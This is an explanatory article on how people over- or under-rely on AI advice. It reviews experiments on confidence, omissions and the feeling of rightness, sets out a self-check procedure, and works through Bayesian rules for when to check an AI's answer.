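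The questionnaire also asked people to rate their own knowledge. People who rate their understanding of AI highly may also rate their reasoning highly, with or without ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not give the questionnaire to the group without AI. The result gives reason to doubt that technical knowledge prevents overconfidence, but it does not show that learning about AI causes overconfidence.

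### Advice that leaves something out

An AI's answer can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could see advice that GPT-4 had written earlier, but the researchers had removed an important step from it. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7.

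In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they chose to see it for 81% of the events. They were more likely to ask for it if they had started out more confident in the AI or less confident in themselves, which is a sensible way to decide when to get help. But many then copied most of the advice. When people had asked for it, 53% of their plans were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% of plans by people who had declined it.

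The advice made plans more complete overall, but it also made people more likely to leave out the one step it did not mention. Plans by people who had seen the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who had declined it. The missing step appeared in 15% of plans by people who had seen the advice and 30% of plans by those who had declined it.

People who decline advice may be better planners, so the second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. This time the researchers had removed three steps from the advice. People who received it again had more complete plans (55.5% against 43.5%), but they included 18% of the removed steps, compared with 25% for the others. The effect was smaller than in the first study, but random assignment makes it much better evidence that the advice caused the omissions.

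A missing step is hard to notice by feel. If an AI never mentions booking a campsite, the reader sees no false statement that conflicts with what they know.

Colombatto and colleagues provide good evidence that receiving advice made people more confident in the AI. They conclude that it also made people more confident in themselves, but on average, people who received advice ended up no more confident in themselves than people who did not. With advice, people's confidence afterward depended slightly less on their confidence beforehand, which suggests that the advice made unsure people a little more confident and confident people a little less so.

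Earlier advice also had no detectable effect on people's confidence before a later event that they planned without advice. The first study had suggested that advice weakened the link between people's confidence and the quality of their plans, but the second did not find this. The evidence for the omissions is stronger than the evidence for any change in how well people judged themselves.

### When people give AI too little weight

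In fact-checking, people can make the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true, and they explained this to participants. Participants could also search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgment and got feedback after every statement.

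People judged 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). When the AI gave a 50% probability that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. For example, when the AI gave a probability of 24%, answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time, but people were right only about 73% of the time.

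Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. For example, 29% of the statements people called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's estimates would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

A simplified version of their model shows how this can change a decision. Suppose half of all statements are true. For one statement, the AI gives an 80% chance that it is true, while a person's own search suggests 30%. If the two sources are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 3/7, which means the statement has about a 63% chance of being true. In the simplified model, people gave their own evidence about 1.6 times its proper weight and the AI's about 0.8 times. The odds are then 4^0.8 × (3/7)^1.6,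 which lowers the chance to about 44%, so the person answers "false".

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent roughly 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. They still gave the AI's advice too little weight, so spending less time on a question does not necessarily mean deferring to the AI.

*AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in how accurate they were and how reliably they expressed confidence. The advice improved people's performance, but less than it could have, because people took too little account of these differences.

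These findings are compatible with Shaw and Nave's. Their 80% figure covers only people who chose to consult the chatbot on that problem, so they were probably looking for help. The fact-checkers saw an AI estimate whether they wanted one or not. They saw only a number, while the chatbot gave an explanation. The fact-checkers could also search for their own evidence.

Both mistakes also occur in Shaw and Nave's data. People never opened the chatbot on 46% of the problems where it was right, and they solved only about 45% of those problems, though they could not have known that it was right. Because the same person might accept a chatbot's mistake on one problem and do without its help on the next, the studies of over-reliance do not show that people generally trust AI too much.

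### The missing measurement

Shaw and Nave suggest that a chatbot's fluent, confident answers weaken the signals that would normally make a person think again. This is close to saying that the answers produce a strong feeling of rightness. It may well be true, but neither their experiments nor the others measured those signals.

| Study | What people rated | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first two experiments | Overall confidence | After all the problems |
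| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | Confidence in each answer | After giving it |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Confidence in each answer, and total score | With each answer, and at the end |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Confidence in themselves and in the AI | Before and after each plan |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Probability that a statement was true | As their answer |

People who report the same final confidence in an answer may have felt very differently about it at first. Suppose two people accept an AI's wrong answer and both say they are 85% sure. The answer felt right to the first person immediately, which could explain why that person stopped thinking. It seemed odd to the second person, who acted on this useful warning by rereading the explanation. She could not find the error, so she talked herself into accepting the answer.

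The confidence ratings that Colombatto and colleagues collected before people saw any advice don't solve this problem, because they cannot show how right that advice felt.

At least three other explanations could account for much of the pattern. One is reasonable deference. People may follow a chatbot because it has usually been right, even if a particular answer gives them no feeling. This fits the findings that people who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, and that ChatGPT users expected it to do better than it did. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments also had no reason to expect the chatbot to be wrong half the time.

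People may also accept an answer to save effort. Someone with little to gain from a correct answer may accept a reply they think has a fair chance of being wrong. The effect of rewards and feedback fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that people were deferring to the chatbot reasonably, since the feedback showed them that it made mistakes.

Finally, the person may already have had the same wrong answer in mind. This is especially likely in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one. Participants may have had a strong feeling of rightness before they opened the chatbot, in which case the chatbot's answer confirmed that feeling but did not produce it.

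### An experiment that could test the link

No published experiment seems to have used the two-response procedure to measure how right an AI's answer feels before people reconsider it. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) comes fairly close, because one of its conditions presents AI help in two stages, but it measures confidence. An experiment on the feeling of rightness could work like this:

1. The participant reads a problem, gives the first answer that comes to mind within a few seconds and rates how right it feels.
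2. An AI's answer appears. The participant quickly says whether they would accept it and rates how right it feels.
3. The problem and the AI's answer stay on the screen, and the participant can think about them for as long as they like.
4. The participant gives a final answer and states their confidence in it.

The main measurements would be how long people spend on step 3 and whether they change their minds. Giving an answer first might make people more attached to it, so half the participants should skip step 1. Another group should skip the ratings in step 2, to check whether being asked about a feeling changes what people do.

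To separate the explanations, the researchers would need to vary several things independently. They could tell some participants that the AI is right 95% of the time and tell others 60%. They could make some of its answers appear a fraction of a second sooner, which in Topolinski and Reber's experiment made the solutions shown to participants seem more correct. They could also pay some participants much more than others for correct answers.

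| Possible reason for following wrong answers | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer feels right | Answers that appear sooner get higher ratings in step 2 and less rethinking, even when people have heard the same thing about the AI's accuracy |
| People defer to an AI they believe is reliable | Acceptance depends on the accuracy they heard about, and ratings of individual answers add little |
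| People want to save effort | Higher pay leads to more rethinking, while ratings in step 2 stay the same |
| People already had the same wrong answer | They mostly follow wrong answers that match their own from step 1 |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Someone might trust an AI because of its record and also stop thinking sooner when a particular answer feels right. The researchers could test this by comparing how one person treats different answers from the same AI. The AI's reputation and the person's general willingness to make an effort would stay roughly constant, so neither could easily explain why the person rechecks one answer and accepts another.

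Even then, a weak feeling of rightness and more rethinking might both come from something else, such as how hard the problem is. The researchers should therefore compare people's responses to the same problems when the AI's answer appears quickly and when it appears after a delay. If the timing changes people's ratings of the feeling but not how much they rethink, as an anchor did in Wang and Thompson's work, the feeling is probably not what makes people accept the AI's mistakes.

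## How to notice the feelings while using an AI

Researchers have not yet measured how right an AI's answer feels before people reconsider it, but anyone can adapt the two-response procedure to track their own feelings. Nobody has tested the six steps below together, and several have never been tested.

Suppose Nina, who has never seen the bat-and-ball problem, comes across a similar one. A notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much does the pen cost? The AI's answer here is made up, since current models solve such puzzles. It is that the pen costs 20 cents, because the notebook is $2 and that leaves 20 cents. Nina rates how right an answer feels from 1 (a guess) to 7 (certain).

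| Step | What Nina writes | Direct test with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before asking, write an answer or "no idea", and rate how right it feels | "20 cents", 6 | Answering first: yes. Rating the feeling: no |
| 2. Say what would show an answer to be wrong | "The prices don't add up to $2.20, or don't differ by $2" | None |
| 3. Read the AI's answer and rate it before thinking further | "20 cents", 7 | None |
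| 4. Ask what produced the feeling | "It agrees with me. Its reason: the notebook is $2" | None |
| 5. Look for the step most likely to fail | "The notebook is $2? The problem says $2 *more*" | One test of a similar prompt, which found no benefit |
| 6. Rate again and note any change | "20 cents", 1. "I misread it the same way" | Only in combination with other steps |

This is worth the trouble because using an AI changes what people have to monitor. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, 2024) compares the user to a manager who delegates work to a team and must then judge the results. The user needs an accurate sense of how well they can evaluate an answer, which is different from how sure they are of it. Nina can evaluate a sum about pens, but she may be unable to judge an answer about contract law, however sure of it she feels.

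### Before asking

People can't easily recover their own first answer after they see an AI's. Once Nina has read "20 cents", she can't easily tell whether she would have thought of it herself. To find out how often AI advice turns a correct judgment into a wrong one, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. The experts generally did better with the AI. But in about 7% of cases, they had been right on their own and went wrong after inaccurate advice. Without the earlier estimates, these cases would have looked like ordinary mistakes.

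Research on answering first usually starts from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. In some versions of the task, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well they found the right ingredient.

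| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses reduced over-reliance, but people still did far worse on these pictures than they would have without an AI. Accuracy on these pictures, which were a quarter of the total, rose from 8% to 27%. That should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 percentage points, but it rose by only 1. People who had to pause must therefore have done worse when the AI was right, scoring roughly 67% instead of 72%.

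The three kinds of pause did not differ reliably, so the experiment did not show that answering first works better than simply waiting. People also found the versions with a pause more complicated. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from the pauses when the AI was wrong.

Working alone first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read a set of documents, some untrustworthy, and write an essay recommending a decision on a local issue. Some people had a chatbot throughout, some had it only for the first or last third of the time, and some didn't have it at all.

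Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late scored 5.77 on average, and those who had it throughout scored 4.71. Among people given 10 minutes, the late group scored 1.86 and the other group 3.49. Only the second difference was statistically reliable on its own, so there is better evidence that starting alone hurts when time is short than that it helps when there is time to spare. But the late group worked without help for two-thirds of the session. Writing "20 cents, 6" takes a few seconds, so someone with a deadline can still do it.

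The second step gives Nina something to rely on besides her feeling. If she applied her test to her own answer before opening the chatbot, she would find the mistake. She probably won't, because an answer that feels like a 6 doesn't seem to need testing. Writing the test down makes her a little more likely to use it later.

I'd expect this step to matter most in the example, and it has no direct test.

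The nearest evidence comes from *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and found that people who resisted it tended to read the task carefully first. Some said they already had a rough outline in mind. But careful people may both read instructions and catch mistakes, without the reading helping them catch the mistakes.

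The second step is hard for some questions. Tankelevitch and colleagues point out that there is no obvious objective measure of whether an AI has written a good email. A person who can't say what would count as a mistake at least learns that their rating will be difficult to check.

### Reading the answer

Nina has to do the third step quickly, because a rating she gives after working through the problem no longer reflects her first impression of the answer. If the reply is long, she can read and rate the conclusion before she reads the explanation.

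Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, show what separate ratings can reveal, although they measured confidence rather than feelings of rightness or error. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. At three points, they gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Before the AI | After its answer | After its explanation |
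|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate. Only its explanation made them more confident, and then only slightly, without improving their accuracy. Someone who gave a single rating at the end could not have seen this.

But explanations can sometimes help people find an AI's errors. In another of their studies, 80 people tried logic problems from the US law school admission test. Those who saw an AI's explanation solved 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer, and they corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5%. Each group had only 20 people, and summaries brought no such benefit in the experiment on displayed reasoning. Still, whether a rise in confidence after reading an explanation is a bad sign depends on what caused the rise.

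That is the purpose of the fourth step, but Nina probably can't identify the cause just by looking inward. Instead, she can look away from the screen and try to restate the reason for the answer. If she can't, the feeling must have come from something else, such as smooth wording, speed or agreement.

Agreement is the easiest of these to spot, because she has her first answer in writing. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis and then heard an AI voice confirm or contradict it. They took 2.7 seconds on average to make their final decision after agreement and 6.0 seconds after disagreement. Even when people kept their original diagnosis, the change in their confidence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale after agreement than after disagreement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion looked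 less closely at its reasoning.

Nina can restate the AI's reason even though it is wrong, so being able to restate a reason does not make it a good one. But it does give her a definite claim to check, that the notebook costs $2.

### Checking a step and rating again

The notebook costs $2 *more than the pen*, so Nina goes back to the test she wrote down. If the pen costs 20 cents, the notebook costs $2.20 and the two together cost $2.40, which is too much. The same algebra as for the bat and ball gives 10 cents for the pen and $2.10 for the notebook.

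The closest test of this step was discouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake. People rated how ready the work was, answered a prompt about the plan and then rated the work again, much as in steps 5 and 6. One group's prompt asked them to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. They overlooked mistakes no less often than people who got no prompt.

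Another group had to say what the AI had assumed at one of its steps. In the raw results, this group overlooked the fewest mistakes, reliably fewer than the group that named a critical step but not reliably fewer than people without a prompt. But when an analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the four groups ranked in exactly the opposite order, with the assumptions group least accurate. The adjusted analysis also reversed the finding that people judged the faulty plans less accurately than the sound ones. It may have counted inaccurate judgments as accurate ones, which would explain the reversals. Until someone settles this, the advantage of asking about assumptions is uncertain.

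*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer helped them recognize flawed claims. Nina also put the numbers back into the problem, which goes further than imagining a failure. Looking for an assumption and then testing it seems reasonable, but no experiment has compared that with only thinking about the assumption. The main drawback is that she checks one step and may miss a mistake in another.

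In the last step, Nina lowers her rating from 7 to 1 and writes down why. She can then tell whether a rating changed after a check or only after more reading. If her rating had risen from 5 to 7 just because she read the explanation twice, she would have no better evidence than before. If she keeps such notes for many answers, she can also compare her feelings with the results.

The procedure takes a minute or two, which is too long for most questions people ask a chatbot. It makes sense only when a mistake would be worse than losing that time.

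### A question the reader knows nothing about

The procedure works in the pen example because Nina already knows enough to find the mistake. Suppose she instead asks what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, which she has never seen. The AI replies that it is a white Fiat Panda. This reply is also invented for the example and may or may not be right.

Nina writes "no idea" for step 1. For step 2 she writes that a scene with Monica in a different vehicle would prove the answer wrong, but she remembers no such scene. The answer feels like a 5, and nothing about it seems odd. The only reason she can find for it is that the Panda is a common car in Italy, which would support a Fiat 500 equally well. The reply has no steps to examine. Her second rating is also 5, and the only useful thing she can add is "not checked".

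Her lack of unease isn't evidence that the answer is right, because a wrong car would have felt just as plausible. She needs to check an outside source, such as the film itself. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count, and another chatbot may have the same gap in its knowledge.

The question comes from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about visual details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI in their experiments would nearly always be wrong. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong, though they often answered the other questions correctly.

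In Marcoccia and colleagues' first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult an AI. In a later experiment without rewards for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Writing "no idea" before consulting an AI might help people remember that they started out knowing nothing about the subject, but the researchers did not test this.

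An AI's links to sources can help if the reader opens them. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which sources helped people reject more of a model's wrong answers. It also found that both sources and explanations made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, so a link may make an answer seem complete.

### Instructions to distrust the AI

A much simpler approach is to tell people to be skeptical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried this with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. Participants classified images, for example as real or fake, first on their own and then with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice got worse for part of the second session. The researchers asked some participants to stay skeptical and review every piece of advice, and gave the rest neutral instructions.

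The skeptical instruction made people perform worse. It did not change how much they said they trusted the AI, and both groups reported more trust after the advice had deteriorated.

One likely problem is that a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong. The notices under many chatbots that AI can make mistakes have the same limitation. Suppose an AI is right 80 times out of 100, and a warning leads someone to reject ten more of its answers at random. On average, they will reject eight right answers to avoid two wrong ones. To benefit from rejecting more answers, they need a way to choose which ones, and the procedure is meant to provide this by pointing to a particular claim.

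### Behavior that goes with over-reliance

People can also look at how they use a chatbot. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used one to rank survival equipment for a trip on the moon, summarize an article and plan a holiday. They looked for patterns in this behavior that went with accepting planted misinformation.

| | More over-reliance | Less over-reliance |
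|---|---|---|
| Starting | Skipped the initial reading | Read the task before asking |
| Copying | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Consulting | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing | Pasted long blocks into place | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Doubting | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Pattern did not appear |

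The last pattern is the most relevant to the feeling of error. These people seem to have sensed that something was wrong, and they asked the chatbot about it. One explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me." The researchers call this monitoring without control, because people noticed a possible problem but did not look for evidence elsewhere.

These are correlations, and the researchers inferred what people were thinking from mouse movements and a questionnaire. The pattern of doubt followed by acceptance comes from nine people. The 15-minute limit may have pushed some participants into copying whatever they had. Frequent copying is a reason to go back and check, but it doesn't prove that anyone has relied on the AI too much.

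### How the procedure fails

Writing an answer first can make a person cling to it. In the visual-puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of initial confidence went with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that disagreed. At that rate, if someone with a confidence of 1 switches half the time, someone with a confidence of 5 would switch only about 10% of the time. Participants generally had good reason to switch, since they solved just 37% of the puzzles alone and the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Yet they reached only about 50% after seeing its answers.

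Clinging shows up in the notes as a long run of disagreements in which the person never changes their answer, including cases where the AI turns out to be right. For numerical answers, a person can also calculate how far they moved toward the advice:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If Nina guesses that a journey takes 40 minutes, the AI estimates 60 and she settles on 46, she has moved 6 of the 20 minutes, or 30% of the way, towards the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about this far on average, but moving halfway is usually reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent. Someone who knows less than the adviser should move further.

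Another failure, easy to see in the notes, is that the ratings never vary, so they can't help Nina choose which answers to check. She may be filling in the same number out of habit, or the answers may all feel the same because they are equally well written. She could try ranking five answers from most to least right instead of rating each one, though nobody has tested whether this works better. If they still seem equal, she should choose what to check on other grounds, such as how much harm a mistake could do.

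The fourth step is the most likely to produce invented explanations. Nina can always come up with a reason why an answer felt right, and "the reasoning was clear" will sound true even if it had nothing to do with her feeling. A useful test is to check whether the same explanation would support a different answer. "The Panda is a common car in Italy" and "the reasoning was clear" both would, but "the two prices add up to $2.20 and differ by $2" fits only one price for the pen.

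People also can't rely on their impression that the procedure is helping. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues found thinking about a critical step failing more helpful than identifying assumptions, but in the raw results, the people who thought about a critical step failing overlooked the most mistakes.

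## Deciding whether to accept, check or suspend judgment

A feeling that an AI's answer is right or wrong is only one factor in deciding whether to accept the answer, check it or suspend judgment. The decision also depends on how often the AI is wrong, how serious a mistake would be and how hard the answer is to check.

Suppose Nina asks an AI whether a $100 pump fits her dishwasher, and the answer is yes. The shop doesn't take returns, so if the answer is wrong she will lose $100. If there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, her expected loss from accepting it is 0.10 × $100 = $10, which is what she would lose on average over many purchases like this one. A check that would reveal the mistake is therefore worth up to $10 of her time and money. In general, she should check when

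probability of error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is greater than the cost of the check divided by the loss from a mistake. If a check costs $5 and a mistake costs $100, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5%.

The rule assumes that the check finds every error. Looking up the part number in the manufacturer's list comes close to that, but rereading the AI's answer does not. If rereading reveals only three mistakes in ten, Nina should multiply the left side by 0.3, which makes rereading worth only $3. A poor check can also lead her to reject a correct answer, and she should add the expected cost of that to the right side.

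### How much a feeling of error should change the estimate

A feeling can help Nina by changing her estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong. To know how much to change it, she needs to know how often wrong answers feel wrong to her and how often right answers do.

No experiment has measured those figures for a feeling of error about an AI's answers. The nearest substitute comes from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which people who opened the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. The calculation counts each rejection as a feeling of error, or an alarm for short.

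Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers and 10% of them are wrong. Of the 1,000 wrong answers, 20.2% (202) raise an alarm, as do 7.3% (657) of the 9,000 right answers.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 202 | 657 | 859 | 23.5% |
| No alarm | 798 | 8,343 | 9,141 | 8.7% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

When Nina has an alarm, the answer is one of the 859 in the first row. Of these, 202 are wrong, so the chance of error is 202 ÷ 859, or 23.5%. Most of her alarms are false because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one overall.

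This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after a new piece of evidence. As a formula:

P(wrong, given an alarm) = P(alarm, given a wrong answer) × P(wrong) ÷ P(alarm)

With the figures above, that is 0.202 × 0.10 ÷ 0.0859 = 0.235.

An answer that raises an alarm is more than twice as likely to be wrong as the average answer. The absence of an alarm lowers the chance of error only from 10% to 8.7%, because about 80% of wrong answers don't raise one. When nothing seems off, the answer is probably right, but almost entirely because the AI is right 90% of the time.

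Rejecting an answer is only a rough measure of sensing that it is wrong. Some people feel uneasy and accept the answer anyway, so the feeling may be more common than rejection. Others may reject an answer because they have solved the problem themselves, without first sensing that the chatbot was wrong. The wrong answers were also unusually tempting, and ordinary mistakes might be easier to notice.

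### When an alarm changes the decision

Nina could check the pump by finding the manual, which would take $5 worth of her time, waiting on hold for the manufacturer, which would take $15 worth, or paying a technician $30. Her expected loss from accepting the answer is about $23.50 after an alarm and $8.70 without one. The table shows the best policy for each kind of check and its average cost per answer, including both the checks and the mistakes she misses.

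| Cost of a check | Best policy | Never check | Check after alarms | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Check everything | $10.00 | $8.41 | $5.00 |
| $15 | Check only after an alarm | $10.00 | $9.27 | $15.00 |
| $30 | Never check | $10.00 | $10.56 | $30.00 |

The alarm affects her decision only if a check costs between $8.70 and $23.50. Below that range she should check even when the answer feels fine, and above it she shouldn't check even when the answer feels wrong. At $15 per check, using the alarm saves her only 73 cents per answer compared with never checking.

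That is a modest gain, but a person whose feelings of error were more accurate would gain much more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received rewards and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.8% of the right ones. People doing mental arithmetic noticed about 65% of their own mistakes and wrongly suspected a mistake in about 5% of their right answers. The next table applies these rates to an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and adds a hypothetical feeling that is equally common for right and wrong answers.

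| | Alarm when wrong | Alarm when right | Chance of error after an alarm | Chance of error without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 23.5% | 8.7% |
| Rewards and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 37.6% | 6.5% |
| Own mental arithmetic | 65% | 5% | 59% | 4% |
| Equally common feeling | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

If a check costs between $6.50 and $37.60, someone with the second set of alarms should check only when an alarm goes off. The third set is better still, but it comes from people judging their own arithmetic, and nobody has shown that people can sense an AI's mistakes as well as their own.

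The feeling in the last row should not affect how an answer is judged, however strong or unpleasant the feeling is. It occurs with 200 of the 1,000 wrong answers and 1,800 of the 9,000 right ones, so 10% of the answers that cause it are wrong, the same share as among all 10,000 answers. If Nina feels uneasy about every answer that involves plumbing, whether or not it is right, her unease is a reaction to the topic and doesn't help her judge whether the answer is right.

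If clear prose makes 90% of an AI's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones feel right, then an answer that feels right is no more likely to be correct than any other. The feeling can be useful again if Nina finds a kind of question on which her ratings of that feeling differ between right and wrong answers.

### Starting error rates

All these figures depend on the starting error rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong before considering any feeling about them. Given the alarm rates in the first chatbot experiment, if an AI is wrong 2% of the time, an answer that raises an alarm has only about a 5% chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong half the time, an answer still has a 46% chance of being wrong when nothing about it feels wrong.

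No single starting rate applies to all AI, or even to all of one model's answers. A model may nearly always be right about the boiling point of ethanol but often be wrong about which car a minor character drives. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which tests factual knowledge in fields including law, health and software engineering, is one of the more useful public sources. But its best-known figure, the "hallucination rate", is easy to misread.

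The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it fails to answer a question correctly. In tests that Artificial Analysis ran in October and November 2026, leading models had rates from 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to 59%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly, so 59% is not the share of all GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that were wrong.

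A model with a high hallucination rate can make fewer mistakes than one with a low rate. For example, a model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other ten would give about six wrong answers. A model that answers 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the other 70 would give about eight. Artificial Analysis scores accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

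Nina needs to know what share of the answers a model gives are wrong. She can estimate this from the model's hallucination rate and its net score on the test, which is roughly the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. If it got a fraction *a* of the questions right, then *a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54, so *a* is about 0.59. It was therefore right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong.

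Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. By the same calculation, it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, so about 21% of the answers it gave were wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but a reader had more reason to check its answers.

These are still not error rates for everyday questions. When Artificial Analysis made this version of the test, it removed questions that had become too easy for the models, so the remaining ones are harder than most of what people ask. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the top score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. That is fair for these questions, but most of the missing 46 points come from questions that the model did not answer, which may leave a reader to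 look elsewhere but don't mislead anyone.

Nina doesn't need to know exactly how often the AI is wrong. With a $15 check, a $100 loss and the alarm rates from the first chatbot experiment, she should never check if the AI is wrong less than about 6% of the time, and always check if it is wrong more than about 17% of the time. Between those rates, she should check only after an alarm, so it doesn't matter whether her estimate is 8% or 14%.

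However, the alarm rates might change as models improve. If developers mostly eliminate the obvious mistakes, a smaller share of the remaining ones will feel wrong. The AI would then be more reliable overall, but an absence of alarm would be even weaker evidence that a particular answer is correct.

### Suspending judgment

When a check isn't worth doing or isn't possible, a person can still decline to answer or act. To weigh this option, Nina needs to know what she would gain from acting on a right answer. Suppose the pump is on sale today, and buying it now will save her $20 if it fits. If she doesn't buy it, she neither gains nor loses anything.

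Accepting the answer is then worth (probability right × $20) − (probability wrong × $100). Paying the technician $30 to check first is worth (probability right × $20) − $30, because she won't buy the pump if the technician finds it doesn't fit.

| | Accept | Pay for the check | Suspend judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an alarm | −$8.20 | −$14.70 | $0 |
| Without an alarm | +$9.50 | −$11.70 | $0 |

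Although the alarm didn't justify paying the technician, it is reason enough not to buy the pump. Without the alarm, she should buy it. So a weak feeling of error can be useful even when it doesn't justify a check, as long as not acting would cause little harm.

Nina should consider the harm that waiting could do, such as more water damage if the dishwasher is flooding the kitchen. She can suspend judgment and still tell someone else what she has found, for example by sending a friend the part number marked "not checked".

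### How access to AI affects "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether people still suspend judgment when an AI can supply an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six film questions and let participants decline to answer any of them. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong, so they could separate the effect of having AI available from the benefit of good advice.

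About 10% of requests to the AI failed in the first experiment, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers they had recorded in advance. In this second experiment, Study 1b, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could press a button to see an AI's answer.

Across the conditions without money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Because the researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, the AI must have led people to give wrong answers to many questions they would have got right alone, not only to questions they would have left blank.

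In Study 2, people also rated their confidence after each question. When no money was at stake, the ratings averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. The lower average includes people who had just written "I don't know", but they account for little of the difference. Even if all of them had rated their confidence at zero, the average for everyone else would be only about 36.

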